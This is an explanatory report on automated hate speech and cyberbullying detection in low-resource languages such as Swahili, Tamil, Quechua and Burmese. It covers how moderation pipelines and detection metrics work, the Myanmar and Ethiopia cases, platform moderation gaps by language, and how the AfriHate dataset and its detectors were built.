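# Automated detection of hate speech and cyberbullying in low-resource languages: benefits, misuse and the limits of transfer

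## What do these detectors do, and what makes a language low-resource?

Hate speech detection uses software to find posts that attack people because of their ethnicity, religion, gender or a similar characteristic. Cyberbullying detection uses it to find repeated online aggression against a particular person. Both rely on a detector, a program that takes in a post and returns a score or a label. Social media companies use detectors to decide which posts to remove, hide or send to a human moderator. Publishers run them on comment sections, and researchers use them to count abuse.

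Early work was mostly on English, which had plenty of digital text and labelled data, meaning posts that people had marked as hateful, abusive or neither. Most other languages, including some with tens of millions of speakers, have little digital text or labelled data. Specialists call these low-resource languages.

### One post through a moderation system

Suppose a trader in Mombasa writes a comment under a news story, half in Swahili and half in English, saying that people from an upcountry ethnic group are all cheats and should stay out of the market. On a large platform, software will usually process that comment before any moderator sees it.

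The system has to identify the comment's language, because that determines which detector scores it and which moderators could judge it. Existing tools often get this wrong for African languages on social media. Muhammad, Abdulmumin and colleagues (2025), in *AfriHate*, a collection of labelled tweets in 15 African languages, attribute much of this error to code-mixing (using two or more languages in one post) and to languages written in more than one script, so they built their own identification tool. Shahid, Elswah and Vashistha (2025), in *Think Outside the Data*, interviewed 22 specialists in Tamil, Swahili, Maghrebi Arabic and Quechua, and heard that data-collection tools often mistook code-mixed posts in Latin letters for English. If the trader's comment is mistaken for English, an English detector scores it, even though half the words were not in that detector's training data.

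The score is typically a number between 0 and 1. Perspective, a free detector from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores "toxicity", which Jigsaw's *How it Works* defines as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to drive someone out of a discussion, a much broader category than hate speech. Someone must then set a threshold, the value above which the system flags a post. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes one model that predicts whether a post is hate speech and separate software that then deletes the post, demotes it so that fewer people see it, or sends it to human reviewers. A platform might delete everything above 0.95, send posts between 0.7 and 0.95 to reviewers, and leave the rest alone.

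If the trader's comment scores 0.8, it joins a queue for human review. Software sorts the queue so that reviewers first see posts that could lead to harm offline or reach a large audience, according to Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review*. Reviewers get the cases that depend on context. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example, since it often depends on how two people know each other, and notes that the same slur can be an attack from one person and self-empowerment from another. Reviewers are supposed to know the language, but one practitioner told Shahid and colleagues that their company had assigned Kenyan moderators content in Swahili dialects they did not understand.

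The trader can appeal if the platform removes the comment, and the platform can restore it. If the detector misses the comment, another user can still report it. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) announces a phased move to "AI-first enforcement" wherever newer systems consistently beat the existing ones in tests. Users will still be able to report content and appeal, and people will still make the highest-stakes decisions, such as final appeals over disabled accounts.

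### Hate speech, offensive language and cyberbullying

The trader's comment is hate speech on most definitions because it attacks people for their ethnicity. If the trader had told a rival "you're an idiot and your fish is rotten", that would have been offensive language, because the insult doesn't refer to a group characteristic. If classmates write "nobody wants you here" under the same girl's photos every evening, that is cyberbullying, because the comments are repeated and she cannot easily defend herself. Any one of them alone might look like part of a brief quarrel.

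Real posts are harder to sort, partly because definitions of hate speech differ. The United Nations' *Understanding hate speech* gives a broad working definition, which covers communication that attacks a person or group, or uses pejorative or discriminatory language about them, on the basis of religion, ethnicity, nationality, race, colour, descent, gender or another identity factor. The same page adds that international human rights law has no universal definition. The United Nations' *UN actions against hate speech* explains that most UN instruments refer more narrowly to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence, because limits on speech must allow for freedom of expression.

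Platforms moderate to keep users comfortable, protect their own reputations, comply with the law and keep advertisers, as Elswah, Bhatia and Thakur (2025) note in *Content Moderation in the Global South*, a comparison of four low-resource languages. Researchers need a rule that labellers can apply to thousands of posts in roughly the same way.

Korre, Muti and colleagues (2024), in *Untangling Hate Speech Definitions*, collected 493 definitions from laws, platform policies, research papers, dictionaries and Wikipedia, and broke each into its components. One Levantine Arabic dataset, they found, uses an English-language academic definition that covers sexual orientation and gender, while the Syrian, Jordanian and Israeli laws they compared it with cover neither. So a post attacking women as a group counts as hate speech in the dataset but may not under any of those laws.

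*AfriHate* labels tweets as hate, abusive/offensive or neutral, and the characteristics that can make an attack hateful include politics, which the UN's list omits. An insult aimed at every supporter of a party is therefore hate speech under *AfriHate* but arguably only offensive under the UN's definition. A detector trained on labels that follow one definition will look less accurate than it is when tested on labels that follow the other. Annotators also disagree when they share a definition. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement among the native speakers who labelled the *AfriHate* tweets ranged from 0.46 for Somali and Tigrinya to 0.81 for Kinyarwanda and Zulu.

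### Precision, recall and the threshold

To measure a detector, researchers run it on posts that people have already labelled and count the errors. Take 1,000 posts, 100 of them hateful and 900 harmless, and an imaginary detector at three thresholds:

| Threshold | Hateful, flagged | Hateful, missed | Harmless, flagged | Harmless, left alone | Precision | Recall | False positive rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
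| 0.3 | 92 | 8 | 138 | 762 | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.153 | 0.56 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 20 | 45 | 855 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.050 | 0.71 |
| 0.8 | 54 | 46 | 6 | 894 | 0.90 | 0.54 | 0.007 | 0.68 |

At a threshold of 0.5 the detector flags 125 posts, of which 80 are hateful. Precision, the share of flagged posts that are truly hateful, is 80/125, or 0.64. Recall is the share of all hateful posts that the detector flags, 80/100. The false positive rate is the share of harmless posts that it flags, 45/900. Precision and the false positive rate both depend on those 45 mistakes but divide by different totals, which is how a detector can flag only 5% of harmless posts and still be wrong about more than a third of what it flags. (One post in ten is hateful here. On an ordinary feed the proportion is far smaller, and precision falls with it.)

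The F1 score combines precision and recall as their harmonic mean:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of the two numbers. A detector that flags all 1,000 posts has a recall of 1 and a precision of 0.10, so its F1 is only 0.18. Macro F1 is the plain average of the F1 scores for each class, so it can hide a poor score on one class. In one test on Yorùbá, a detector trained by Muhammad and colleagues had an F1 score of 84 out of 100 on abusive posts, 81 on neutral ones and 7 on hateful ones. Its macro F1 was 57, even though it was close to useless for detecting hate.

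F1 measures a detector's performance at one threshold. Average precision summarizes performance across all thresholds, as the area under the curve that plots precision against recall. To calculate average precision, we rank the posts from highest score to lowest, compute the precision down to each truly hateful post, and average those values. If the only two hateful posts in a short list rank first and third, the precisions are 1/1 and 2/3, and the average precision is 0.83. A detector that ranked posts at random would score roughly the share of hateful posts in the data, or about 0.10 in the earlier example.

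Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 cuts wrongful flags from 45 to 6 but misses another 26 hateful posts. No threshold avoids both errors with this detector. F1 is higher at 0.5 in this example, but it weights precision and recall equally, and a platform may have good reason to weight them differently. A false flag takes a minute of a reviewer's time if someone checks flagged posts, whereas a user loses their post if the system deletes them automatically.

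In 2025, Meta tried to reduce wrongful removals. It had estimated that one or two of every ten removals in December 2024 may have been mistakes, and Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) says that mistakes in the United States then fell by half. Meta raised its thresholds, but it also switched off some error-prone systems and added layers of review, so outsiders cannot tell how much the thresholds contributed. Over the same months, the prevalence of bullying and harassment on Facebook rose slightly, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.07–0.08%, which Meta attributes to a burst of sharing in March.

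Meta now publishes its "enforcement precision", the percentage of removals that were correct (*Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025*, 2025). It is around 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram (*Community Standards Enforcement Report*, 2026). These are global averages over all languages and all kinds of violation, so precision on Swahili hate speech could be 60% and barely affect them.

A threshold that works in one language may be wrong for another. *Uncovering a German Toxic Language Bias in Google's AI Tool*, from USC Information Sciences Institute, describes an experiment in which researchers translated German tweets into English and ran both versions through Perspective. The German versions scored 8.5% higher on average, so a single cut-off would flag German speakers more often. The gap appeared even though Perspective officially supports German and German data are plentiful.

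### What a low-resource language lacks

Elswah and colleagues define a low-resource language as one without high-quality and varied training datasets, however many people speak or write it. English accounts for about 64% of websites but is spoken by 16% of the world's population, while most languages have a smaller share of websites than of speakers. Nigatu and colleagues (2024), in *The Zeno's Paradox of 'Low-Resource' Languages*, read 150 papers that use the term and found little consensus on what it means. The most common criterion was a lack of labelled data. Others included poverty, political neglect, shortages of linguists and devices, and how little say communities have in what others build for them. The number of speakers is a poor guide to a language's digital support. Cherokee, with around 2,000 speakers, has better support than Kalaallisut, the official language of Greenland, with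 about 50,000.

Swahili has an estimated 80 to 100 million speakers and Tamil about 80 million, and both have a great deal of everyday online text. That text is hard for researchers to obtain because X, Meta and Reddit have all restricted access to posts in recent years. *AfriHate* draws on tweets collected before Twitter ended free academic access.

Labelled examples are scarcer than text. *Cross-lingual Offensive Language Detection* (Jiang and Zubiaga, 2024) reviews 67 studies that transferred detection from one language to another and lists their datasets. Tamil appears several times, once with 60,000 YouTube comments, but Swahili and Quechua do not appear. *AfriHate* has since added about 21,000 labelled Swahili tweets, its largest collection for any language, so whether Swahili has "few labels" now depends on the comparison. Labelling also needs people with local knowledge. For example,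 the word *aboki* means "friend" in northern Nigeria but can be an insult in the south.

Quechua, a group of related languages in the Andes with 8 to 10 million speakers, has too little of nearly everything needed to build a detector. The little text that exists is split among several varieties, and Quechua specialists complained to Shahid and colleagues that technology companies rely on outdated Bible translations and colonial-era writing. A lecturer in Peru said that the datasets their team creates are often the first of their kind, and that labelling takes months because it relies on volunteers. Elswah and colleagues found that some users chose to post in Quechua instead of Spanish because Quechua posts often went unmoderated.

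Ready-made tools follow the same pattern. Perspective covers 18 languages, including Hinglish (mixed Hindi and English) but not Swahili, Tamil or Quechua. It will go offline after 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Meta, by contrast, says its newer systems cover the languages of 98% of people online, while its older ones covered around 80 languages. Wider coverage does not mean the systems are accurate in every language, and Meta has not published their precision by language.

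Unequal funding explains much of this. Shahid and colleagues cite a 2021 report that Meta spent 87% of its global misinformation budget on the United States, home to about 10% of its users. Swahili researchers told them that they could not buy graphics processors, the chips used to train large models, in Kenya or Tanzania and had to borrow access through contacts in America.

When labelled posts are scarce, engineers usually start with a multilingual language model, such as Google's mBERT or Facebook's XLM-RoBERTa. Engineers train such a model on unlabelled text in many languages at once, typically by hiding words and adjusting the model until it predicts them well. The model cuts text into short pieces and represents each piece as a list of numbers, and sentences with similar meanings in different languages tend to end up with similar numbers. The model is then fine-tuned, which means training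 it again, much more briefly, on labelled posts until it outputs "hateful" or "harmless" instead of a missing word. Because the first round of training already captures a good deal about the language, a few thousand labelled posts can make the model much better at this task.

How much a pretrained model helps with a language depends on how well its original training served that language. Several specialists whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed said these models perform poorly on their languages. One reason they gave is that the models split words according to which letter sequences are frequent, a method that suits English. In Quechua, a single word can express a whole clause. For example, *rimanqakuma*, "they will definitely speak", has separate parts for speaking, the future and the emphasis, and splitting it in the wrong place breaks up those parts. A Quechua linguist reported that results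 improved significantly once words were split according to the grammar.

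## Why build detectors for languages that lack them?

The usual case for building detectors in low-resource languages goes like this. Hateful posts contribute to violence offline. Platforms act mainly on the posts that their software can find. The software also tends to be worst in places where courts, police and the press are weak, so a post that slips through meets no other safeguard. If all of that is true, a working detector for Burmese or Amharic could prevent far more harm than another small improvement in English. (It also has to be true that taking posts down reduces the harm, which is a separate question.)

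The claim about violence is the hardest to test. Myanmar and Ethiopia are the two best-known cases.

### Myanmar

In 2017 an army campaign in Myanmar drove more than 700,000 Rohingya, members of a Muslim minority, from their homes. About 10,000 died. Leung, in *Digital Multilingualism and Platform Governance*, describes how little Facebook had in place to moderate Burmese posts beforehand. When a viral post set off violence in 2014, the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator, who was based in Dublin and was out at dinner without a work laptop. The post stayed up for hours while colleagues tried to reach the moderator. By 2015 Facebook had either two or four such moderators (Leung gives both numbers) for 7.3 million users in Myanmar. Its software also handled Burmese poorly. Burmese text did not move to Unicode, the standard way of encoding characters, until 2019, and Facebook's translation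 tool once turned a call to kill every *kalar*, a slur for Muslims, into "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar".

Most people in Myanmar had come online only recently and knew the internet mainly as Facebook. A 2016 report by the mobile industry body GSMA found that many considered posts there as reliable as independent news (cited in Fortune, 2018). In August 2018, a year after the worst of the violence, *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (Stecklow, 2018) reported that Reuters had found more than 1,000 posts, comments and images attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims still on the site. Some had been there for years. Facebook had no employee in the country and used contractors in Kuala Lumpur. According to Reuters (2018), it relied heavily on users to report hate speech because its systems struggled with Burmese script.

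United Nations investigators thought Facebook had mattered. Marzuki Darusman, the chair of their fact-finding mission, spoke in March 2018 of the "determining role" of social media, as Time reported. In its report that August, the mission called the role "significant", a milder word. It also described decades of discrimination against the Rohingya, and hate speech from the army that the civilian government did nothing to stop, according to Opinio Juris' *‘The Role of Social Media is Significant’* (2018). A later UN body, the Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar, examined 43 Facebook pages and 10,000 posts from July to December 2017. It concluded in 2024 that coordinated campaigns on those pages were part of a broader strategy to dehumanise the Rohingya before and during the army's attacks.

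That is good evidence that the hatred on Facebook was organised and that it accompanied the violence. We can't tell from it how much of the violence would have happened anyway. An army already set on burning villages might have run the same campaign just to win public support. It also had radio, newspapers and its own officers to spread the message if Facebook had taken the pages down.

### Ethiopia

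The link between a particular post and a particular death is closer in Ethiopia. During the 2020–2022 war between the federal government and forces from the northern region of Tigray, a viral Facebook post identified Meareg Amare, a chemistry professor at Bahir Dar University, as Tigrayan and alleged that he had ties to the region's ruling party. Gathimba (2026), in *Meta Returns to Kenya's High Court Over Hate Speech in Ethiopia*, describes what followed. Users called him a snake, and some complained that the posts were only warning him and urged others to act quickly. On 3 November 2021, three weeks after the first post, a group of men followed him home from the university and shot him dead outside his house.

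His son Abrham Meareg sued Meta in Kenya in December 2022. He sued alongside Fisseha Tekle, an Amnesty International legal adviser whom other posts had falsely accused of being an agent for the same party, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan constitutional research organisation. They allege that Facebook's recommendation systems promoted hateful and inciting posts during the war. allAfrica's *Kenya* reports that they are asking for a $2.4 billion fund for victims, though Leung puts the claim at $1.6 billion.

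Meta replied that Kenyan courts had no power over a company not registered there, and that Facebook's terms of service require disputes to be heard in US courts. The High Court rejected this in April 2025 because Facebook's moderation centre was in Nairobi when the case began. It referred the case to the Chief Justice to appoint a panel of judges, and Meta asked for permission to appeal, according to Amnesty International (2025). The next hearing, on whether the petitioners may add new evidence, which Meta opposes, was set for 12 November 2026. Nearly four years after the suit began, the court had not yet considered whether Facebook contributed to the professor's death.

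The order of events makes a link plausible. To prove one, the petitioners would probably have to show that the killers saw the posts, or that nobody would have gone looking for him if the posts had not existed.

### Studies that compare places

Case histories can't show what would have happened without the posts. The economists Müller and Schwarz tried to find out by comparing towns in Germany. In weeks with more anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook, violent crimes against refugees rose more in towns with heavy social media use than in otherwise similar towns with less, according to *Race, Ethnicity and National Origin-based Discrimination in Social Media and Hate Crimes* (2019). If a news story about refugees had caused both the posts and the attacks, and Facebook had played no part, attacks should have risen about as much that week in towns where few people used it.

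Müller and Schwarz also studied whether Donald Trump's tweets had helped to spread anti-Muslim hatred in the United States. They found a 38% larger increase in hate crimes between 2010 and 2017 where exposure to social media was higher, according to *A Survey of Online Hate Speech through the Causal Lens* (2021).

These studies are better evidence of cause and effect than anything from Myanmar or Ethiopia, but towns where people use social media heavily may differ in other ways that make them react more strongly to the same news. The researchers controlled for many such differences, but not for those they couldn't measure. They also measured exposure to social media as a whole, so we can't tell from their results how much violence a platform would prevent by deleting only the hateful posts.

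It is also unclear how far the results apply elsewhere. Both countries have police forces that record hate crimes, and individuals or small groups committed most of the crimes. The same posts might do more damage in places where police ignore such crimes. If an army plans the attacks, though, the posts might have little effect on the number of deaths.

Violence can also increase online hate. *The Effect of Extremist Violence on Hateful Speech Online* (2018) used more than 150 million hateful messages from Twitter and Reddit, covering 19 months, to estimate what people would have posted if particular extremist attacks had not happened. After attacks, more messages directly advocated violence than the estimate predicted. A simultaneous rise in hateful posts and violence is therefore weak evidence that the posts came first, and each may well increase the other.

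There is fairly good evidence that social media can increase hate crime in rich countries. In Myanmar and Ethiopia, there is strong evidence that hatred spread on Facebook alongside the killing, but nobody has measured how many deaths it caused. Given how bad the outcome was, this evidence seems enough to justify precautions, but not to estimate how many lives a Burmese hate speech detector would have saved.

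### Do platforms act only on what they can detect?

Software finds most of the hate speech that Facebook removes. In the second half of 2024, Facebook removed 12.2 million pieces of content for hateful conduct and found 95% of them before any user reported them, according to company data collected in Human Rights Myanmar's *A year of hate speech and Facebook moderation in Myanmar* (2026). A year later, it removed 2.5 million and found between 66% and 74% of them before users reported them.

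User reports could in principle fill the gap where detectors are weak. Human Rights Myanmar, a campaign group, tested this between August 2025 and July 2026. It collected 232 Facebook posts which, in its judgement, international law would allow or require a state to restrict. It then watched each post for a month without intervening.

By the end of the month 132 posts had gone, though outsiders can't tell whether software, other users' reports or the people who posted them were responsible. The group reported the remaining 100 from ordinary accounts inside Myanmar. Facebook took down three, and another 13 came down after the group appealed against every rejection. That left 84 posts online, or 36% of the original sample.

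The group found the posts through keyword searches, recommendations and referrals, so we can't infer much from the sample about Burmese hate speech in general. The 100 posts it reported had also been on the site for at least a month, which probably made them harder cases than average. Even so, a success rate of 16 in 100 after a report and an appeal suggests that users can't do much about posts the software misses. Facebook rejected most of the reports exactly 96 or 120 hours after receiving them, and most of the appeals after exactly 156 hours. Because of this timing, the group suspects that some expired without anyone assessing them, but it couldn't confirm this.

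The sample also indicates what a detector would have to recognise. Three-quarters of the posts mocked people's identity or used slurs, and 61% accused whole groups of being criminals or terrorists (a post could do both). Only 1% incited imminent physical harm, although the group had reported the most dangerous posts immediately and left them out of the count. A detector that looked only for threats would have missed nearly all of these posts. The accusation against Meareg Amare would also have been difficult to detect, since a post can give a man's ethnicity and supposed politics without using a hateful word.

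But platforms don't always act on what they find. In Ethiopia, Gathimba writes, Facebook preferred "soft actions" to removing hateful and inciting posts, because removal might have hurt its engagement metrics. Local organisations that Meta had recruited as "trusted partners" to report dangerous posts said the company responded complacently, and one recalled staff replying that they were not "arbiters of truth". APC's *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia* recounts a 2020 *Wall Street Journal* investigation that found Facebook reluctant to apply its hate speech rules to several politicians from India's ruling party, a problem that a better Hindi detector would not have solved.

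A platform without a detector for a language will miss most hate speech in it, but a platform with one may still choose to leave hate speech up, as the steep fall in removals during 2025 also suggests. Facebook could still detect hate speech that year, but in January its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, had announced a policy of "more speech and fewer mistakes", under which automated systems would concentrate on illegal and high-severity violations. Human Rights Myanmar can't show that the policy caused what it saw in Myanmar, partly because Meta publishes its enforcement figures only globally, not by country.

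### Languages offered and languages moderated

Facebook lets people post in any language they can type, and supports far fewer in other ways. Leung gives these figures:

| On Facebook | Languages |
|---|---|
| Known to be in use | about 160 |
| Available as menu languages | 114 |
| Community Standards published | 97 |
| Automatic translation of posts | 92 |
| Covered by human moderators | about 50 |
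| Covered by automated hate speech detection | about 30 |

The last figure may be several years old. It is also well below the 80 or so languages that Meta gives for its older systems, probably because Meta counts every kind of violation. Even by Meta's higher count, Facebook for years invited people to use it in languages that it could not moderate.

A language can also appear in one of these rows and still get very little support. Facebook had fewer than 50 Urdu reviewers in mid-2022, although India, where millions speak Urdu, has more Facebook users than any other country. In Sri Lanka, only two people were reviewing posts in Sinhala, the majority language, before anti-Muslim riots in 2018 that reportedly killed three people and destroyed 232 homes. APC, an international network of digital rights groups, takes the number of reviewers from a consultancy that Meta hired to investigate. Facebook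 has about five million users in Afghanistan but has not translated its rules into Pashto or Dari, the country's two official languages, so many of those users cannot find out what they may post or report.

A company can know that a country is at risk and still be far behind in covering its languages. Meta put Ethiopia in its highest risk category in late 2020 and built detectors for Amharic and Oromo, two of the country's most widely spoken languages, but the Kenyan lawsuit alleges that the company could review content in only four of the 85 languages spoken there.

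Hate speech is easier for a platform to stop in advertisements than in ordinary posts, because the platform approves each advertisement before anyone sees it. In 2024, according to APC, investigators submitted 22 advertisements to Meta in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English that used derogatory language about Muslims and called for their elimination. Meta approved 14 of them, and three more after small changes that left the message intact.

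Figures on spending are harder to find. The best known, that 87% of Meta's misinformation budget went to the United States, comes from the Facebook Papers, internal documents that a whistleblower leaked in 2021. It is five years old and does not cover hate speech, so it is at best a rough guide to what Meta spends on detectors today. The commercial incentive behind that split remains, since North America brought in 38% of Meta's revenue in 2024 with about 9% of Facebook's users. *Inequalities and Content Moderation*, which concentrates on Africa, argues that companies give too few moderators and too little AI to markets they regard as marginal to their profits.

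More recent numbers come from Europe, where the Digital Services Act requires large platforms to report how many moderators they have for each language. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compared those reports with estimates of how much people post in each language, based on 375 million tweets and about 26,000 YouTube videos. Relative to the amount of content, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic had on average 55% as many moderators as English on YouTube and 7.5% as many on X. About 16 million people in the EU used X in countries where it had no moderator for the national language. X had roughly as many moderators for Italian as for Bulgarian, although people posted 78 times as much in Italian.

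Spanish and Portuguese are not low-resource languages. There are plenty of Spanish speakers to hire and Spanish texts to train on, so a lack of data can't explain why X has so few Spanish moderators. Some of the gaps in Urdu or Sinhala that companies blame on technical difficulty may also have other causes. YouTube has proportionally more moderators for most EU languages than for English, so neglect of languages other than English isn't inevitable.

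Even in Europe, outsiders know little about how well automated moderation works in each language. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (2026) found that only Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X reported figures on automated moderation by language, although the rules require all the large platforms to do so. Outsiders know less about the rest of the world. In 2021 the Oversight Board, an independent body that Meta set up to review its decisions, recommended that the company publish error rates by country and language. In February 2026 Meta still listed the recommendation as "in progress".

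### Equal protection

Some advocates argue that if a platform invites people to post in Hausa and earns money from their attention, it owes them the same protection it gives people who post in English. This argument doesn't depend on hate speech leading to violence, because a Hausa speaker who sees her ethnic group compared to vermin every day has a complaint even if nobody ever attacks her.

This argument leads to different priorities. If the aim is to prevent killing, Meta should work first on languages spoken where conflict is likely, such as Amharic and Burmese, before turning to Quechua. But Quechua speakers have as good a claim to a detector as anyone if the aim is equal treatment.

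What platforms should equalise is less obvious. Leung reports that Facebook would need around 800 Burmese moderators to match its ratio of reviewers to users in Germany, but thinks a single ratio for every language is impractical because resources are limited and levels of risk differ greatly. She instead proposes a minimum ratio for each language. Platforms that fell short would have to tell users so in their own language, and all platforms would publish the accuracy of their software and moderators for each language. Platforms could instead equalise results, so that a Tamil speaker is no more likely than an English speaker to encounter hate speech or have a legitimate post removed. That would be fairer, but a company would need accurate measurements in every language to know whether it had succeeded.

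Companies can reply that they aren't governments, and Leung accepts that they don't owe their users what states owe their citizens. Leung also accepts that the return on supporting a language is lower when its speakers are fewer and poorer. Under the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, companies should identify and reduce foreseeable harm, and take more care in conflict zones, but the principles are not binding law. Cost is a reasonable argument against supporting a language with 2,000 speakers, but a much weaker one against supporting Punjabi, which has 118 million speakers and had no translation of Facebook's rules when the Oversight Board raised the matter in 2021.

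### Weak institutions and poor detectors

Sceptics doubt that software is the right place to start. Euronews (2018) reported that the UN mission concluded Myanmar's civilian government had let hate speech thrive, destroyed documents and failed to protect minorities from the army, and had thereby "contributed to the commission of atrocity crimes". On this view, the Rohingya needed a government that would restrain its soldiers, which a Burmese classifier could not have provided.

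That is surely right about the main cause. Detectors can still be useful, because a company can build one in months, whereas a country may need decades to build trustworthy courts. Governments that have no better way to deal with hateful posts may also block whole platforms. Sri Lanka temporarily blocked Facebook, WhatsApp and Instagram during the 2018 riots, which cut off people trying to check on relatives as well as people organising attacks.

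The sceptics' point is stronger when applied to how a company spends its money. About a year before the war in Ethiopia, David Kaye, then the UN's expert on freedom of expression, urged social media companies to set up rapid channels for local groups to report dangerous posts. Such a channel needs no training data, and a local group would have understood what it meant to call a man a Tigrayan party agent in Bahir Dar in 2021. But someone at the company has to respond to the reports, and Meta's partners in Ethiopia said Meta failed to do so.

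A second worry is that a poor detector may be worse than none, because it will silence people who have done nothing wrong while the company claims to have solved the problem. Nicholas and Bhatia, in *Toward Better Automated Content Moderation in Low-Resource Languages*, note that Meta, Google and others responded to criticism of their underinvestment by deploying multilingual models they said could handle dozens of languages. A cheaper option is to translate posts into English and judge the translation. *Linguistic Inequity in Facebook Content Moderation* tested that approach on Mandarin posts and found that English-speaking reviewers who read translations disagreed with native speakers about how harmful the posts were.

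A video from Nigeria shows how a platform can nominally cover a language but barely moderate it in practice. It showed violence against men the attackers accused of being gay, in a country where same-sex relationships are a crime. The people in it spoke Igbo, which has about 33 million speakers, but the caption was in English, so Meta's software classified the video as English and sent it to English-speaking reviewers. Three of them decided it broke no rules. On appeal, the software misidentified the language as Swahili. Even if it had identified Igbo, Meta would have sent the video to reviewers who work from machine translation and don't know Nigeria. The video had more than 3.6 million views over five months before the Oversight Board ordered its removal.

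Whether a poor detector does more harm than good depends largely on what happens after it flags a post. Suppose six in every ten posts it flags are harmless. If reviewers who speak the language check each one, the mistakes waste their time, but the detector may still be worth having because it finds posts they would otherwise have missed. Without such reviewers, the company can either ignore the detector or let it delete posts automatically, in which case most of the people whose posts it deletes will have done nothing wrong. Languages that lack detectors usually lack reviewers too, so introducing a detector on its own is most dangerous for the languages that seem to need one most.

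Meta appears to be moving away from human review. It announced 8,000 job cuts in May 2026, some of them in the teams that deal with hate speech and incitement, and in June there were reports that it planned to replace 90% of its content moderation with AI. If it does, it will have fewer people who can tell when a Sinhala or Oromo detector is wrong.

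## How is a detector built when labelled data are scarce?

Building a detector for a language with few labelled examples requires finding posts in that language, having native speakers label them, and training a model on the few thousand posts that result. Muhammad and colleagues did this for 15 African languages and released the 90,437 tweets in *AfriHate*, along with their keyword lists and every annotator's labels. Outsiders can therefore follow most of the process and see where it went wrong.

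### Finding the tweets

Hateful posts are rare, so labelling tweets at random would mean paying people to read mostly harmless ones. The team instead searched for tweets that were likely to be hateful. Twitter's data service supported only two of their languages, Amharic and Tigrinya, so they relied on keywords, hashtags, locations and particular accounts. Native speakers and two existing lexicons supplied keywords, and social media influencers asked their followers to submit more through an anonymous form. The lists differed greatly in length, with 626 hateful or abusive terms for Kinyarwanda and 49 for Nigerian Pidgin.

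Keyword searches also returned many harmless tweets. Most tweets in a Hausa trial batch were neutral, because words like *aboki* are insults only in some regions. For eight languages, the team therefore had annotators pick out tweets that looked hateful or abusive before full labelling. For Kinyarwanda and Twi, native speakers collected all the tweets by hand, partly from the accounts of public figures who often post abuse.

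The mix of hateful, abusive and neutral tweets in each language's set therefore depends on how the team searched as well as on what people post. Hateful tweets make up 58% of the Tigrinya set and 3% of the Yorùbá set. In the Twi set, unlike in an ordinary feed, 84% of the tweets are abusive and fewer than 5% are neutral.

Keyword lists also go out of date. A Tanzanian researcher told Shahid and colleagues that during the violence around Kenya's 2007–08 election, people spread hatred with the word *madoadoa*, "spots". By the 2022 election they had switched to *sipangwi*, "I am not told what to do", from a popular song. A list made for the first election would have missed the new word. The researcher couldn't study the change because they had no access to posts from either election.

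Platforms have since made such work harder. TikTok opened research access only to people in the United States and Europe, and some of the researchers whom Shahid and colleagues interviewed have stopped studying online harm in their regions. Others copy posts by hand or ask people to donate WhatsApp messages, which is slow and yields small, inconsistent datasets.

### Who labels them, and how far they agree

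Crowdsourcing sites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk have hardly any workers who speak these languages, so Muhammad and colleagues recruited and trained native speakers, between three and eleven per language, with another native speaker in charge of quality. Three or four people labelled each tweet, and the majority label was used. According to *Beyond Majority Voting* (2026), which reuses the individual labels, a two–two split counted as hate in Amharic, Oromo, Somali, Tigrinya and Yorùbá. A detector for those languages is therefore trained to classify as hateful some tweets that half the annotators thought were not.

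The agreement scores of 0.46 to 0.81 are easier to interpret when converted into percentages. The measure, Randolph's kappa, compares the share of pairs of annotators who chose the same label, P, with the third of pairs who would match if everyone picked among the three labels at random:

κ = (P − 1/3) / (1 − 1/3)

Two annotators agreed about 64% of the time for Somali and Tigrinya (a score of 0.46) and about 87% of the time for Kinyarwanda and Zulu (0.81). Muhammad and colleagues suggest that agreement was high in Kinyarwanda, Twi, Hausa and Zulu partly because someone had already filtered the tweets, so we can't conclude that Zulu speakers agree about hate more than Somali speakers do.

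Agreement also doesn't guarantee that the annotators are right, because they may all miss the same thing. A Tamil researcher told Shahid and colleagues that *shuttlecock* is a derogatory term for Muslim women who wear the burka. The researcher's team included feminist activists and survivors of harassment, who recognised such terms. They also saw that "you are my sweetheart" can be part of a campaign of harassment, whereas gig workers, who are usually men, would rate it as harmless.

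Dialects cause similar problems. Some interviewees complained that companies treat Tamil or Swahili as a single language, although each has dozens of dialects. A former employee of one social media company recalled that it had two Arabic-speaking moderators for the region from Morocco to Iraq during the Arab Spring.

Newer projects have tried to choose annotators more carefully. For *BIDWESH* (2025), experts in three regional dialects of Bangla translated 3,061 sentences into their own dialect and then labelled them. This ensures the labellers understand the dialect, but a translated insult may not be one that people in Chittagong would use. *ALTO* (2026), a collection on gender-based abuse, drew its main annotators from civil society groups in Jordan, Kenya, Benin and Nigeria. All were women, and most languages had only two or three at a time, so a label may still reflect the views of very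 few people. *Beyond Majority Voting* instead keeps the disagreements between annotators and groups annotators who tend to label alike, so that a model can learn several points of view. A platform would still have to decide whose view should count when it removes a post.

### Training on a few thousand tweets

Muhammad and colleagues compared three ways of building a detector from labelled tweets. They fine-tuned four language models built for African languages on the whole training set, usually 2,500 to 5,000 tweets per language. AfroXLMR-76L was the best of the four. They also tried SetFit, a method designed to learn from a handful of examples. Finally, they gave large language models (LLMs), which can follow written instructions, a definition of each label and between zero and twenty labelled tweets.

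| Method | Average macro F1 |
|---|---|
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned on each language separately | 76.5 |
| AfroXLMR-76L, fine-tuned on all 15 languages together | 78.2 |
| SetFit, 20 examples | 53.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B (open LLM), no examples | 37.0 |
| Gemma 2 27B, 20 examples | 58.9 |
| GPT-4o (closed LLM), no examples | 62.7 |
| GPT-4o, 5 examples | 68.7 |
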